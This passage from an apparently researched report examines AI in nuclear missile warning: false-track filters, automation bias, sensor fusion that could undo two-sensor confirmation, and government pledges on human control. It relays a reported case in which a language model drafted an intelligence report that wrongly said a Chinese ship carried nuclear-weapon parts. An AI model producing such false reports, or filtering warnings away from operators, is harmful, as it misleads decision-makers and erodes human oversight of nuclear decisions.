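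It is unclear how much AI is already used in missile warning. The Space Force expected to accept its false-track filter in early 2025, but in November 2026 *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described the benefits as following "if successful". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems without adequate safety frameworks, and calls for every nuclear-armed country to conduct a review.

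### Faster fusion and fewer false alarms

Supporters argue that AI would give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* makes this argument about early warning, but cautions that AI able to track other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race. AI would probably save little time at the start of an attack, because in Marsh's timetable most of the delay before radar confirmation is spent waiting for the missile to come into a radar's view, which software cannot shorten.

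AI could help more by resolving doubtful alarms sooner. In the illustrative crisis calculation, saving even a few minutes per alarm can greatly reduce the chance that one is still unresolved at the deadline. Agahi suggests using AI to compare a launch's infrared signature with earlier ones and to look for patterns that point to a faulty sensor. The second method would have suited the circuit failure of June 1980, although officers recognized that error within minutes without AI.

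Fewer false tracks would also leave operators more time for the doubtful ones. Stengel notes that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, so the burden is growing. Among the filter's backers, Stengel says the software will still show operators the tracks it classifies as false, leaving the decision to them, while Sodders says its purpose is to reduce the number of false events they see. Showing operators every track would save them less work, but hiding some would remove part of the decision from them. Operators may also trust the remaining tracks too readily, a problem known as automation bias.

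The most serious objection is that combining the sensors in one model could undo dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two different kinds of sensor. If the same software interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one error could make both appear to show an attack, and even rare shared errors remove much of the value of confirmation. Displaying each sensor's data separately would preserve the check, as would predicting the impact outside the model, because the law of gravity does not change between training and use.

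Using intelligence reports adds a further risk because, by Blair's account, NORAD let intelligence help confirm a warning. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept it. The title overstates this evidence, since preparing to intercept a ship is many steps from war. But a similar report during a crisis could make a false alarm from one sensor look confirmed.

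Agahi adds that AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. The Norwegian rocket posed this difficulty, and the context in that case was a diplomatic note. Software with access to the note could have matched it to the track in seconds.

### What governments have promised

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

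The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning that leads to it. People controlled the launch decision in every false alarm from 1960 to 1995, so a warning system could repeat all of those false alarms without breaking the promise. France and the United Kingdom have gone further by promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. "Informing" seems to include early warning, though involvement could mean only that an officer reads out a computer's report.

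The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution of December 1, quotes both statements. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The General Assembly's record gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the United States and Russia had both opposed the text in committee, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The American delegation objected that a broader resolution on military AI risked leading to centralized global control of the technology.

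Talks have continued without the nuclear powers accepting new limits. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting in Geneva as the first under UN auspices on military AI and international security. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that in early December the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons, none of which has such weapons or a warning system that could trigger their use, called on nuclear-armed states to keep all their weapons under human control.
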